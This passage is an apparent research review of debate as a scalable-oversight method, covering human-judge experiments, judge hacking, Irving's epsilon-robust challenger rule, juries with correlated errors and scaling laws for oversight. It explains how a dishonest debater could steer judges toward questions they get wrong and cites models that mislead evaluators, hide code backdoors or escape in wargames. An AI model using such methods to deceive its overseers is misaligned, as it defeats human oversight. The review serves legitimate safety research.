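### Stories the judge cannot read

Debate didn't help human judges in the first experiments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who hadn't read the full text then chose between the answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

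A longer format worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which used hard questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. This information asymmetry simulates a model that knows more than its evaluator. The debaters were people, mostly students from New York University's debate team. In each turn they could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Software highlighted the quotations, so the judge knew they were in the story.

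After each round, the judge estimated how likely each answer was, asked the debaters any questions she had, and decided whether to continue. She scored higher for accurate probabilities and lost a little for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). In debates, they saw an average of only 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have been right only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

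Consultants mostly misled judges by leaving out evidence. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence.

Michael and colleagues also replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 and found no benefit from debate, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges rejected 87% of the wrong answers it argued for as a consultant, so an opponent had little deception left to expose. It was also a poor debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated its earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. Newer models have out-persuaded elite human debaters in conversations about policy, so the results with human debaters are probably the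 better guide to current AI.

The 84% warrants caution. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, and the group of debaters changed over the months, so part of the 10-point gap could come from who took part. Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the average judge scored −0.89 in human debates, compared with −1 for someone who answered "50%" at the start without reading anything.

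Judges made about 25 mistakes in the human debates. In 46% of these mistakes, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. In a third of them, the judge ended the debate too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so the debaters couldn't respond to her latest reasoning. Better debaters and stricter rules about stopping could prevent many of these mistakes. But more skill would also help the dishonest debater, and Michael and colleagues point out that their debaters may have missed strategies that would defeat the judge.

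*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions with language models set up to be more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and 900 words in total, and software again marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers chose the 21 human judges from a group of 30 after training, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.

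These judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The Youden index therefore rose from 0.20 with only the question and answers to 0.76 with a debate. In an earlier study, people who had the whole text scored 89% on questions of this kind, but Khan and colleagues kept only the clearest questions, on which such readers would probably do better. Debate helped the judges even though its arguments were selected for persuasiveness, which could have favoured lies over the truth. In tests with AI judges, this selection made verdicts more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

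### Judges who already have a view

Evaluators often have beliefs about the things they judge, unlike people judging a debate about an obscure short story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people with existing beliefs about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it before and after a debate or consultancy. With debate, they were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%, perhaps partly because the models had already learned the facts.

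In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten less familiar topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror-image molecules. Their experiments included 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, each writing up to 100 words per round. The debaters had no hidden text or verified quotations. Participants were told not to look anything up.

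For one topic, supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether they believed that people had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two claims about the United States in the 1970s. The first, which the researchers counted as right, was that the country banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The second was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate over the two claims, and chose again. In the debate, one copy of Claude cited Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

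| What participants read | People | Right before | Right after | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 56 → 66 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 63 → 71 |

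The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 57.6% is a modest score on a question with two answers. The gain also looks more impressive because this group began below 50%. Random guessing the second time would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. The consultancy group began 10 points higher. The debate group's final score was 9 points above the consultancy group's, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

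The people in the second, fourth and fifth rows did the same thing up to their second answer, since their discussions came later, so pooling them gives a steadier estimate. The accuracy of these 324 people rose from 48.5% on their first answer to 58.6% on their second, after the debate, when their Youden index was 0.17. Training on their verdicts would push a model weakly in the right direction, and the wrong claim would win 41% of the debates.

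The changes of mind are better evidence that debate helped. In those three groups, 16% of the people who started with the right claim abandoned it after the debate, while 35% of those who started with the wrong claim switched to the right one. In the consultancy group, the corresponding figures were 44% and 41%. Participants there seem to have moved towards whatever the consultant was arguing for, and they became much more confident but no more accurate.

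Debate raised accuracy most among people whose general belief about the topic was false. In the group of 92, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while that of people with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Those with false beliefs stayed below 50% in every version of the experiment. If most of a developer's evaluators shared a false belief, debate would make them more accurate, but they would still reward the wrong answer more often than the right one.

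Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related claims. The 89 people in the third row read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, close to the score of people who judged the claim they had read about. But 58.4% wasn't significantly better than guessing, so the evidence that the benefit carries over is weak.

The researchers assigned each debater in this experiment a claim and required it to argue in line with the matching general belief, so the model with the false claim about American policy also had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. A model that chose its own answer could pick a falsehood that is easier to defend. Carro and colleagues therefore say their results concern the average case and not the worst one. They also wrote the claims themselves and did not have outside experts check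 them.

### Panels and confident verdicts

One way to get more accurate verdicts from modestly accurate judges is to combine their votes. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, put them into 72 groups of three after the fact, and counted the majority's choice as the group's verdict. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest score in any of the human experiments. After the debate, the two voting rules differed by only two groups out of 72, which is too few to favor either rule.

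Voting helped about as much as it would if people made their mistakes independently. In that case, the majority of three people who are each right 59% of the time is right about 63% of the time. Mistakes that people share would not cancel out like this.

Discussing the debate afterward did not clearly improve judges' accuracy, but it made them more confident. In one version, small groups chatted by text for three to ten minutes while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the claims. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and confidence rose again.

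A developer could also discard verdicts from people who aren't sure. Across the judges that Carro and colleagues pooled for this test, accuracy was 61.3%. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised it to 75.0% but left just 27.6% of the verdicts. The discarded verdicts would probably come mostly from questions that people find hard, where a stronger model most needs supervision. The method also depends on confident verdicts being more accurate, but in the consultancies confidence rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly.

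### When one debater uses rhetoric

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win votes through style. The study used four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. The 369 judges, who hadn't read the stories, each read one six-turn debate and earned an extra $0.50 for naming the culprit.

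The researchers wrote one plain debate for each story, then made altered versions by rewriting only one side's arguments. The rewritten side either kept returning to its opening account of the facts, used more words and supporting detail, relied on a logical fallacy, or used professional-sounding jargon. Both debaters had instructions not to invent facts. There were 68 debates, four plain and 64 altered.

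66.9% of judges sided with the first speaker when that speaker's arguments had been altered, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker's had been. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the manipulated side (p = 0.002). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the results can't show which technique works best or whether each one works.

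A shift of this size would matter in training. Suppose judges would be right 70% of the time in a plain debate, and the dishonest side gains 8.6 points from its style. Accuracy falls to about 61% and the Youden index from 0.40 to 0.23, so the push towards right answers weakens by more than 40%. But the experiment never gave both sides the same advantage. In a real training run, the honest debater would also learn to use persuasive language, which might cancel out some of the effect.

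The altered debates were also a selected sample. Liu and colleagues showed each one to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore overstate the effect of randomly chosen rhetoric. But training a model to win debates would select its rhetoric in a similar way, so the selected sample may be more relevant to adversarial models.

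Judges were bad at noticing the manipulation. When asked after their verdicts, 55% of those who had read an altered debate reported some bias in it, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side. These judges had voted for that side less often than the others had (48% compared with 63%). Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. The judges who identified the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit, since that side was telling the truth in half of the altered debates. Judges who knew the technique used didn't resist it any better.

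Unlike in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges' confidence was not a useful guide to their accuracy here. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, so a developer would have gained nothing by keeping only confident verdicts.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But each story was always debated in the same order, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in the two stories that judges found easiest, so the stories' difficulty could account for some or all of the gap. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 72% and 66% were right about those two stories, compared with 51% and 29% for the other two. An earlier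 study with AI judges, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), found an advantage for the second speaker instead. Developers can avoid the problem by having both debaters write at the same time and showing the two sides in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiment.

Only about 51% of all 369 judges named the real culprit, and the share was the same for plain and altered debates. These debates gave judges almost no help in finding the truth, even without deliberate rhetoric.

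### Why the results differ so much

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | What the judge couldn't see | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | People | People new to the text | The full text | About the same | No benefit |
| Michael and colleagues | Student debaters and other people | The same pool of people | The story, apart from verified quotations | 74% with a consultant | 84% |
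| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The same pool of people | The story, apart from verified quotations | 80% with a consultant | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, selected for persuasiveness | 21 trained and selected people | The story, apart from verified quotations | 60% alone, 78% with a consultant | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92 online participants | No hidden text, but no looking things up | 41.3% before the debate | 57.6% |
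| Liu and colleagues | AI models, some using rhetoric | 369 online participants | The detective story | 50% by guessing | About 51% |

Debate may help a judge more when it gives her information she lacks than when it has to change a belief she already holds. Carro and colleagues suggest this to explain why AI judges gained more in the experiment by Khan and colleagues than in their own. It fits the human results too, since people who haven't read a story have no beliefs about it to change. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the judges of the detective debates hadn't read the stories either and did no better than guessing.

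Verified quotations probably account for much of the difference. With them, a dishonest debater can't invent evidence without the judge noticing, and an honest one can prove part of what it says. In the debate about supersonic flight, a judge who had never heard of Concorde had only one debater's word that it existed. But accurate facts weren't always enough in the detective debates, where both sides had to stick to the story and argued about what the facts meant. In the story of a stolen necklace, one suspect's large coat pockets distracted many judges from the heel marks in the carpet that pointed to the thief. Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 85% of the time in that story, and the others only 25%. Relying on physical evidence didn't help in another story, however.

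One or two rounds of debate didn't make judges more accurate in the study by Parrish and colleagues, which may be because longer debates give each side more chance to answer the other. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the mistakes involved stopping after a single round. But length can't explain why judges' accuracy differed by 30 points between two later studies, by Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues. Both used three rounds, with at most 900 and 600 words in total, respectively.

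The judges also differed between experiments. Michael and colleagues told theirs the correct answer after every debate so they could learn from their mistakes. The better half of these judges were right at least 90% of the time in human debates. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and dropped nearly a third of them. Carro and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, recruited people online who each judged a single debate. Practice and selection may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of debate in the earlier experiments, although the same judges did worse with a consultant.

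Finally, the debaters had different reasons to argue well. The students competed for places on a leaderboard, and Khan and colleagues selected arguments likely to persuade. Claude Opus 4.5 was only instructed to defend its claim, and in the altered detective debates only one side got help with its style. None of the debaters in the table had trained on people's verdicts. Wen and colleagues did train a small reading model that way, and it came to mislead its evaluators more often than not, but it had no opponent to expose it. A debater trained on human verdicts would face an opponent with the same training, and these experiments don't show which of the two would gain more from it.

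## What if debaters steer the judge towards questions people get wrong?

A debater trained on people's verdicts could learn which questions people get wrong. Since the debaters help choose the small question that a person answers at the end, a debater with a false case can try to steer the debate towards a question where people make mistakes. This is a form of judge hacking, winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on supervising more capable AI, Voudouris (2026) argued that debate is vulnerable to this whenever the judge makes systematic errors.

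### Why a low error rate isn't enough

Suppose a judge gets 99% of these small questions right. If the protocol picks the final question at random, her verdict is wrong 1% of the time. Now suppose a debater can choose among 1,000 questions, and her errors on them are independent. The probability that she gets at least one of them wrong is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996

so the debater almost always has a mistake available. Better judging helps less than one might expect. A judge who errs on only 0.1% of questions still leaves a 63% chance of an available mistake, and getting that chance down to 1% would take a judge who errs on one question in 100,000.

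The debater also has to find the mistake, and the question has to matter to the conclusion. But training can reward a debater for reaching such questions even if it doesn't know why people get them wrong. Real errors cluster in certain kinds of question rather than occurring independently, so some sets of 1,000 questions would contain none, but a debater can also learn that pattern in training. When Egashira and colleagues planted faults in an automatic checker, models exploited a trigger that worked reliably but not one that worked half the time.

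A dishonest debater on either side can exploit people's errors. If a true argument has 1,000 steps, a dishonest challenger can look for one that people wrongly reject. A dishonest proposer has a harder job, because people must accept every false step in the argument, and an honest challenger will pick the one they are most likely to recognise as false. But one false step can be enough to reach a false conclusion, and there may be many ways to write the argument.

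In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the challenger draws the next subclaim at random. If a program made the draw instead, a dishonest challenger couldn't steer the judge, although the proposer would still write the questions. Random human error is a different problem, because a single lost debate convicts the proposer. If people wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest proposer would lose at least one of the roughly 300 debates needed in the earlier example about 95% of the time. The proof doesn't account for such errors because it treats people's answers as the truth. In practice, a developer would have to allow a few losses and compare how often honest and dishonest proposers lose.

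A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well she will do against an adversary. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. Suppose a question has one right answer and 99 wrong ones, and the judge prefers the right answer to all but one of the wrong ones. She is right in about 99% of comparisons between the right answer and a wrong one, but the most persuasive answer is wrong, and a model trained to win will learn to give it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a related measure of how much a method favors truth-telling over deception. This measure will overstate how well the method works if the deceptive model in the test is bad at finding what people get wrong.

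### Letting the challenger overrule people

In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving, who had introduced debate with Christiano and Amodei and now works at UK AISI, proposed a rule for dealing with systematic error. He starts from a procedure M that would reach a safe answer by consulting people as often as necessary. M is too expensive to run in full, so debate is a way to skip most of its steps. People appear in M as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer:

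H: X → ΔY

X is the set of possible questions and Y is the set of possible answers. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so we use ΔY, the set of probability distributions over answers.

M can only ask H questions, so it has to cope with H's errors by itself. It can average out random errors by repeating a question, but to get around systematic errors it has to find different questions that people answer correctly. Irving thinks this requires a lot of M. He considers a less capable procedure that would be safe if people made no errors or only random ones, and assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, though nobody knows which ones. He measures this fraction under a probability distribution μ (mu), which sets how much each question counts.

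The new rule gives the challenger some power to overrule people. The challenger chooses a set of questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, it can replace people's answer with any answer it likes. If R(x) = 1 means that question x is in the set, the set has to satisfy

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

An honest challenger can use this allowance to correct the mistakes that a false argument relies on, but a dishonest one can use it to make correct answers wrong. Irving concludes that when both models have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win if and only if it has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

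Suppose a claim is true if at least 50 of 99 papers support it, and people judge each paper. The papers count equally, and ε is 10%, so Irving's rule lets the challenger overwrite nine answers. If only 45 papers support the claim but people wrongly count another eight as supporting it, the total is 53 and the false claim would pass an ordinary debate. An honest challenger can correct those eight and win. If 66 papers support the claim and people judge them all correctly, a dishonest challenger can only bring the count down to 57, so the claim stands. But if only 55 papers support it, the challenger can bring the count down to 46, and the true claim loses.

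The honest proposer also has to allow for people's own mistakes. If people wrongly dismiss nine of the 66 papers and the challenger overwrites nine more answers, only 48 are left. To be certain of winning, the proposer needs an argument that can withstand errors on a fraction 2ε of the questions. A proof with 1,000 equally weighted steps that must all hold would fail once ε reached 0.1%, because the challenger could then overwrite one answer.

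The challenger can't write out its set of questions because there are far too many. Irving suggests saving a copy of the challenger after it has seen the main question. The developer asks the copy whether it would overrule people on a particular question, then resets it so it doesn't remember that question. The developer can check that the copy doesn't overrule people too often by asking it about a sample of questions from μ. With ε at 1%, the copy should overrule people on about ten questions in a sample of 1,000. A copy that really overruled people on 2% of questions would overrule them on ten or fewer in the sample only about 1% of the time.

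This requires the copy to work out a great deal in advance, which Irving says could be very hard. He considers building the set during the debate, but the same question can come up in different branches of an argument, so it isn't clear how to divide the allowance between them. He is also unsure what the rule achieves when the models have limited computing power, since the challenger could then choose only sets it can describe efficiently.

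Resetting a model also has to erase everything it knows about earlier questions. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) base a different method on resetting in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, and they warn that the method's guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the developer doesn't reset. The same would presumably apply to Irving's saved copy.

### Which questions should count?

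The assumption that people are wrong on at most ε of questions depends on μ, the distribution of questions. Irving considers two candidates: the questions people normally receive and the questions trained debaters generate.

Suppose people get 1% of ten million ordinary questions wrong, which is 100,000 questions. Debaters might learn to end every debate on one of 1,000 questions from those 100,000. People would still satisfy the assumption with ε at 1%, but they would be wrong in every debate. Irving therefore concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make debate safe.

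In principle, his rule would let an honest challenger correct the answers to all 1,000 questions, which make up only 0.01% of ordinary questions. But a dishonest challenger could also overwrite all those answers, even if they were correct. A true claim that depended on such unusual questions would then have little chance of winning.

A comment on the proposal makes this point with an analogy. An oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop takes the place of people, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so the challenger can overwrite all of them. The proposer can then win only if it can prove its claim without the oracle. The commenter wasn't sure how relevant this was and asked whether the challenger chooses its set after seeing the main question. It does in the version with a saved copy, so the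 worry seems to apply.

A developer who takes μ from the debaters' own questions can at least observe it by running the trained models and recording what they ask. But people may be wrong on a much larger fraction of those questions, since a debater gains from asking questions that people get wrong. μ will also change whenever the debaters change, so an old measurement of people's errors may no longer hold.

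### Can anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, asked how an experiment could establish ε. Developers want people's judgement mostly on questions where they have no correct answers to check it against.

Irving gave two replies. The first is that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers than an ordinary judge. If the developer also knows μ, which Irving concedes is hard, they can have the team check a sample of the judge's answers. The second is that the developer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on a task such as AI safety research, then lower it a little. Irving doesn't think this is a great option, but he expects developers to set some safety parameters this way.

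Checking a sample is practical if the error rate doesn't have to be tiny. If the team found no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen answers, the developer could be 95% confident that the judge's error rate was below 1%. But the team would miss any mistakes it couldn't recognise, and a much stronger model might look for questions that the team also gets wrong.

Irving's other option can show how much protection is possible without stopping useful work, but it doesn't measure people's errors. Suppose useful work stops when ε exceeds 2%, but people are wrong on 5% of questions. The developer would set ε slightly below 2%, and nothing in the procedure would reveal that this was too low.

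### Fixing the questions in advance

Debaters have less room to steer the judge if somebody sets the questions before they start. The single-model protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* do this by having the developer describe the whole calculation in advance. The calculation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers it receives doesn't change its result.

This definition counts errors over the calculation's own questions, so we don't need to choose between ordinary questions and the debaters' questions. The result is still right if people get no more than a fraction ε of the calculation's questions wrong. The model can't add a question just because people tend to get it wrong. In some versions, however, earlier answers affect which questions come later. Whoever designed the calculation could also have included misleading questions by accident.

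Robustness also makes the model's claims easier to check. The model reports an answer for every question, and the result can be false only if more than a fraction ε of those answers are wrong. If ε is 10% and the result is false, a random sample of 44 answers has at least a 99% chance of including a wrong one. Guan and colleagues use this idea in a more efficient protocol. In a test with an image classifier in place of a human judge, the checker consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, while running the largest calculation directly would have required 67 million consultations. These checks catch a model that misreports what people would say, but not people's own mistakes, which can affect the result once they exceed the fraction ε.

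Many important judgements aren't robust in this sense. *How to Avoid Debate* gives the example of a model that writes a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If the contract has 200 passages and people miss one harmful clause, only 0.5% of their answers are wrong, but their verdict on the whole contract is wrong too. A developer would also struggle to list in advance every question that matters for an open-ended task such as research.

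### Asking a jury

Repeating a calculation can make it more robust. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, similarly proposes debate-by-jury, in which several people judge a debate.

The mathematics goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, describes as the source of much of the intuition for combining judges. Suppose three judges decide independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p). The total is

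p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Suppose three judges vote independently. If each is right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 6.4% + 28.8% = 35.2% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever way the judges already lean, so it makes them less accurate on questions that most people get wrong.

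| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time on every question | Each right 40% of the time on every question | Each right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 51% |

The judges in the second and last columns average 60% accuracy. If each judge is equally good at every question, a jury of 101 is almost always right, but if half the questions mislead most of the judges, a jury of that size does worse on average than a single member. If a debater could steer every debate to the misleading questions, the jury would be right 2% of the time.

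A jury can raise average accuracy while making steering more effective. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on nine tenths of questions and 30% of the time on the remaining tenth. One judge is right 75% of the time overall, and a jury of eleven is right 90% of the time. But on the difficult tenth, the jury is right only 8% of the time, compared with 30% for one judge.

### When jurors share their mistakes

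A jury is very effective against steering if its members make independent errors. If five judges each get 1% of questions wrong, the majority is wrong on about one question in 100,000. A debater who can choose among 1,000 questions has a more than 99.99% chance of having one that a single judge gets wrong, but only about a 1% chance of having one that the jury gets wrong. But if one question in 1,000 misleads every judge, the debater has a 63% chance of having such a question, and adding more judges won't reduce it.

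*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of shared mistakes. If K judges each have error rate e, and the average correlation between their errors is r, the variance of the panel's error is

(1/K) × e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)r]

When r is 0, the variance keeps falling as the panel grows. When r is positive, the variance never falls below r × e(1 − e), so even a huge panel is worth no more than 1/r independent judges. With a correlation of 0.25, the limit is four judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth about two. The formula describes how much a panel's errors fluctuate, so it understates the danger of a bias that pushes every judge the same way.

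AI judges often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* tested all ten possible three-judge juries from its five best models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge beat the whole panel, because the weaker judges made similar mistakes and could outvote it. Replacing a human jury with several language models may therefore add less protection than the number of votes suggests.

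People may differ from one another more than language models do. But even if their errors are mostly independent on average, a few questions can mislead nearly everyone. In one of the detective stories that Liu and colleagues used, the same false lead distracted many judges.

A jury can correct one juror's lapse of attention or odd opinion, and it can fill a gap in one juror's knowledge if most of the others know better. It can't supply evidence that none of the jurors has seen. It also helps little when they all lack the necessary expertise, which becomes more likely as the capability gap grows. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased judgement and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. A more varied jury seems more likely to help with bias than with a lack of expertise.

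Developers could try to choose a panel of judges who make different mistakes. *SLMJury* points out that choosing the best such panel of AI judges requires knowing which judge errs on which question, which nobody knows when the panel is in use. A split vote can at least alert the developer to a difficult question, but there is no such warning when all the judges agree on the wrong answer.

### What experiments on judges could show

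Experiments are needed to measure how much people's errors overlap. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argued that AI safety needs researchers who study people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits them with the idea that debate helps only judges who are above some minimum level of capability. The jury theorem has a similar threshold at 50%, but the threshold for debate may be different and may vary with the subject.

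UK AISI bases part of its research agenda on their article. One suggestion is to give more weight to confident ratings, or to people whose confidence has matched their accuracy. Another is to pool the ratings of several people. It would be useful to test both on questions chosen by an adversary, because confidence and agreement are least helpful when people are confident in the same wrong answer.

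UK AISI also proposes testing how small changes affect a debate's outcome. The proofs require arguments that survive a few errors, but developers may be unable to prove that a real argument does. An experimenter could change a few of the human answers in a debate and see whether the conclusion changes. If random changes often overturned the conclusion, the argument would be too fragile. Even if random changes rarely did, a debater might still overturn it by choosing which answers to attack.

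Other proposed experiments concern ambiguous language. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could use it to win, since a judge may accept a sentence under one reading when the rest of the argument relies on another. They suggested cross-examination, in which the opponent can question an earlier saved copy of the debater about what it meant. AI debaters are better suited to this test than people because they can be reset to an earlier state, which experiments with human debaters can only approximate.

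Psychologists know a lot about predictable errors. For example, people's numerical estimates drift towards a number they have just seen (anchoring), and adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others they prefer. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues say in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text. Anchoring could matter in doubly-efficient debate, where the proposer states how likely people are to agree with a claim before they vote. Showing them that number might influence the vote it was meant to predict. Hiding it would be an easy precaution, and an experiment could measure how much difference that makes.

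The most useful result would be people's accuracy on each question, because with an average of 60%, a jury of 101 could be right 98% of the time or only 51%, depending on how accuracy varies between questions. If 20 people answered each question, a developer could usually tell a question that 80% of people get right from one that only 40% do. The developer could then look for what the harder questions have in common and keep debates away from them. But this only works for questions with known answers, and a model much stronger than its judges could steer towards questions that nobody knows the answer to.

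## What happens to a weak judge as models grow stronger and train against it?

Researchers have to train a model on its judge's verdicts to find out whether it learns to exploit that judge's errors, and training takes more verdicts than people can easily give. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against AI judges in 42 runs, each of which used at least 9,600 verdicts. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes to judge a reading answer. At that rate, a single run would take one person at least 480 hours.

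Researchers therefore often use a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. This also lets them vary the capability gap by pairing models of different strengths. But an AI judge may make different mistakes from a person.

### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated overseers the way chess players are rated. They had up to 14 language models play four games in which one model tries to get away with something and another, the overseer, tries to stop it. Each model received a separate Elo rating for each role. If O is the overseer's rating and M is the rating of the model it oversees, then

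P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − O)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or 9%.

These ratings measure skill at a single game. Engels and colleagues predicted them from each model's general ability, using a line with up to three parts. Below some minimum ability, a model can't really play and its rating stays flat. Above that, the rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as possible and more ability stops helping. The slope of the rising part is the number of game points a model gains for each point of general ability. For example, if the slope is 0.5 for both roles and both lines start at the same level, an overseer 400 points behind in general ability is 200 points behind in the game and wins 24% of the time.

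In three of the four games, general ability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents. In debate, where the overseer is the judge, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not mislead them any more effectively. The exception was a game in which one model hides a fault in a program and the other looks for it. Stronger models won more often when hiding the fault, but only because more of their planted faults worked. Their working faults were no more likely to go undetected than those of weaker models.

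Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a weak overseer could control a much stronger model through nested oversight. The overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on up to the target, and every step has to succeed. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
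|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the target gets stronger. Debate, at 51.7%, looks much better than the other games, but a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time, so this is close to no oversight.

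Extra steps help only when the overseer has an advantage in the game. Suppose one point of general ability is worth one game point in both roles, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent. If the opponent is 400 points more capable, the advantage offsets the gap and a single step succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Without the advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and both of the smaller steps succeed 6% of the time.

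I would not put much weight on the exact percentages. The tested models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so any result for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. The ratings came from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, and a model can win votes without being more capable. The researchers also only instructed the models to deceive, without training them on the results.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

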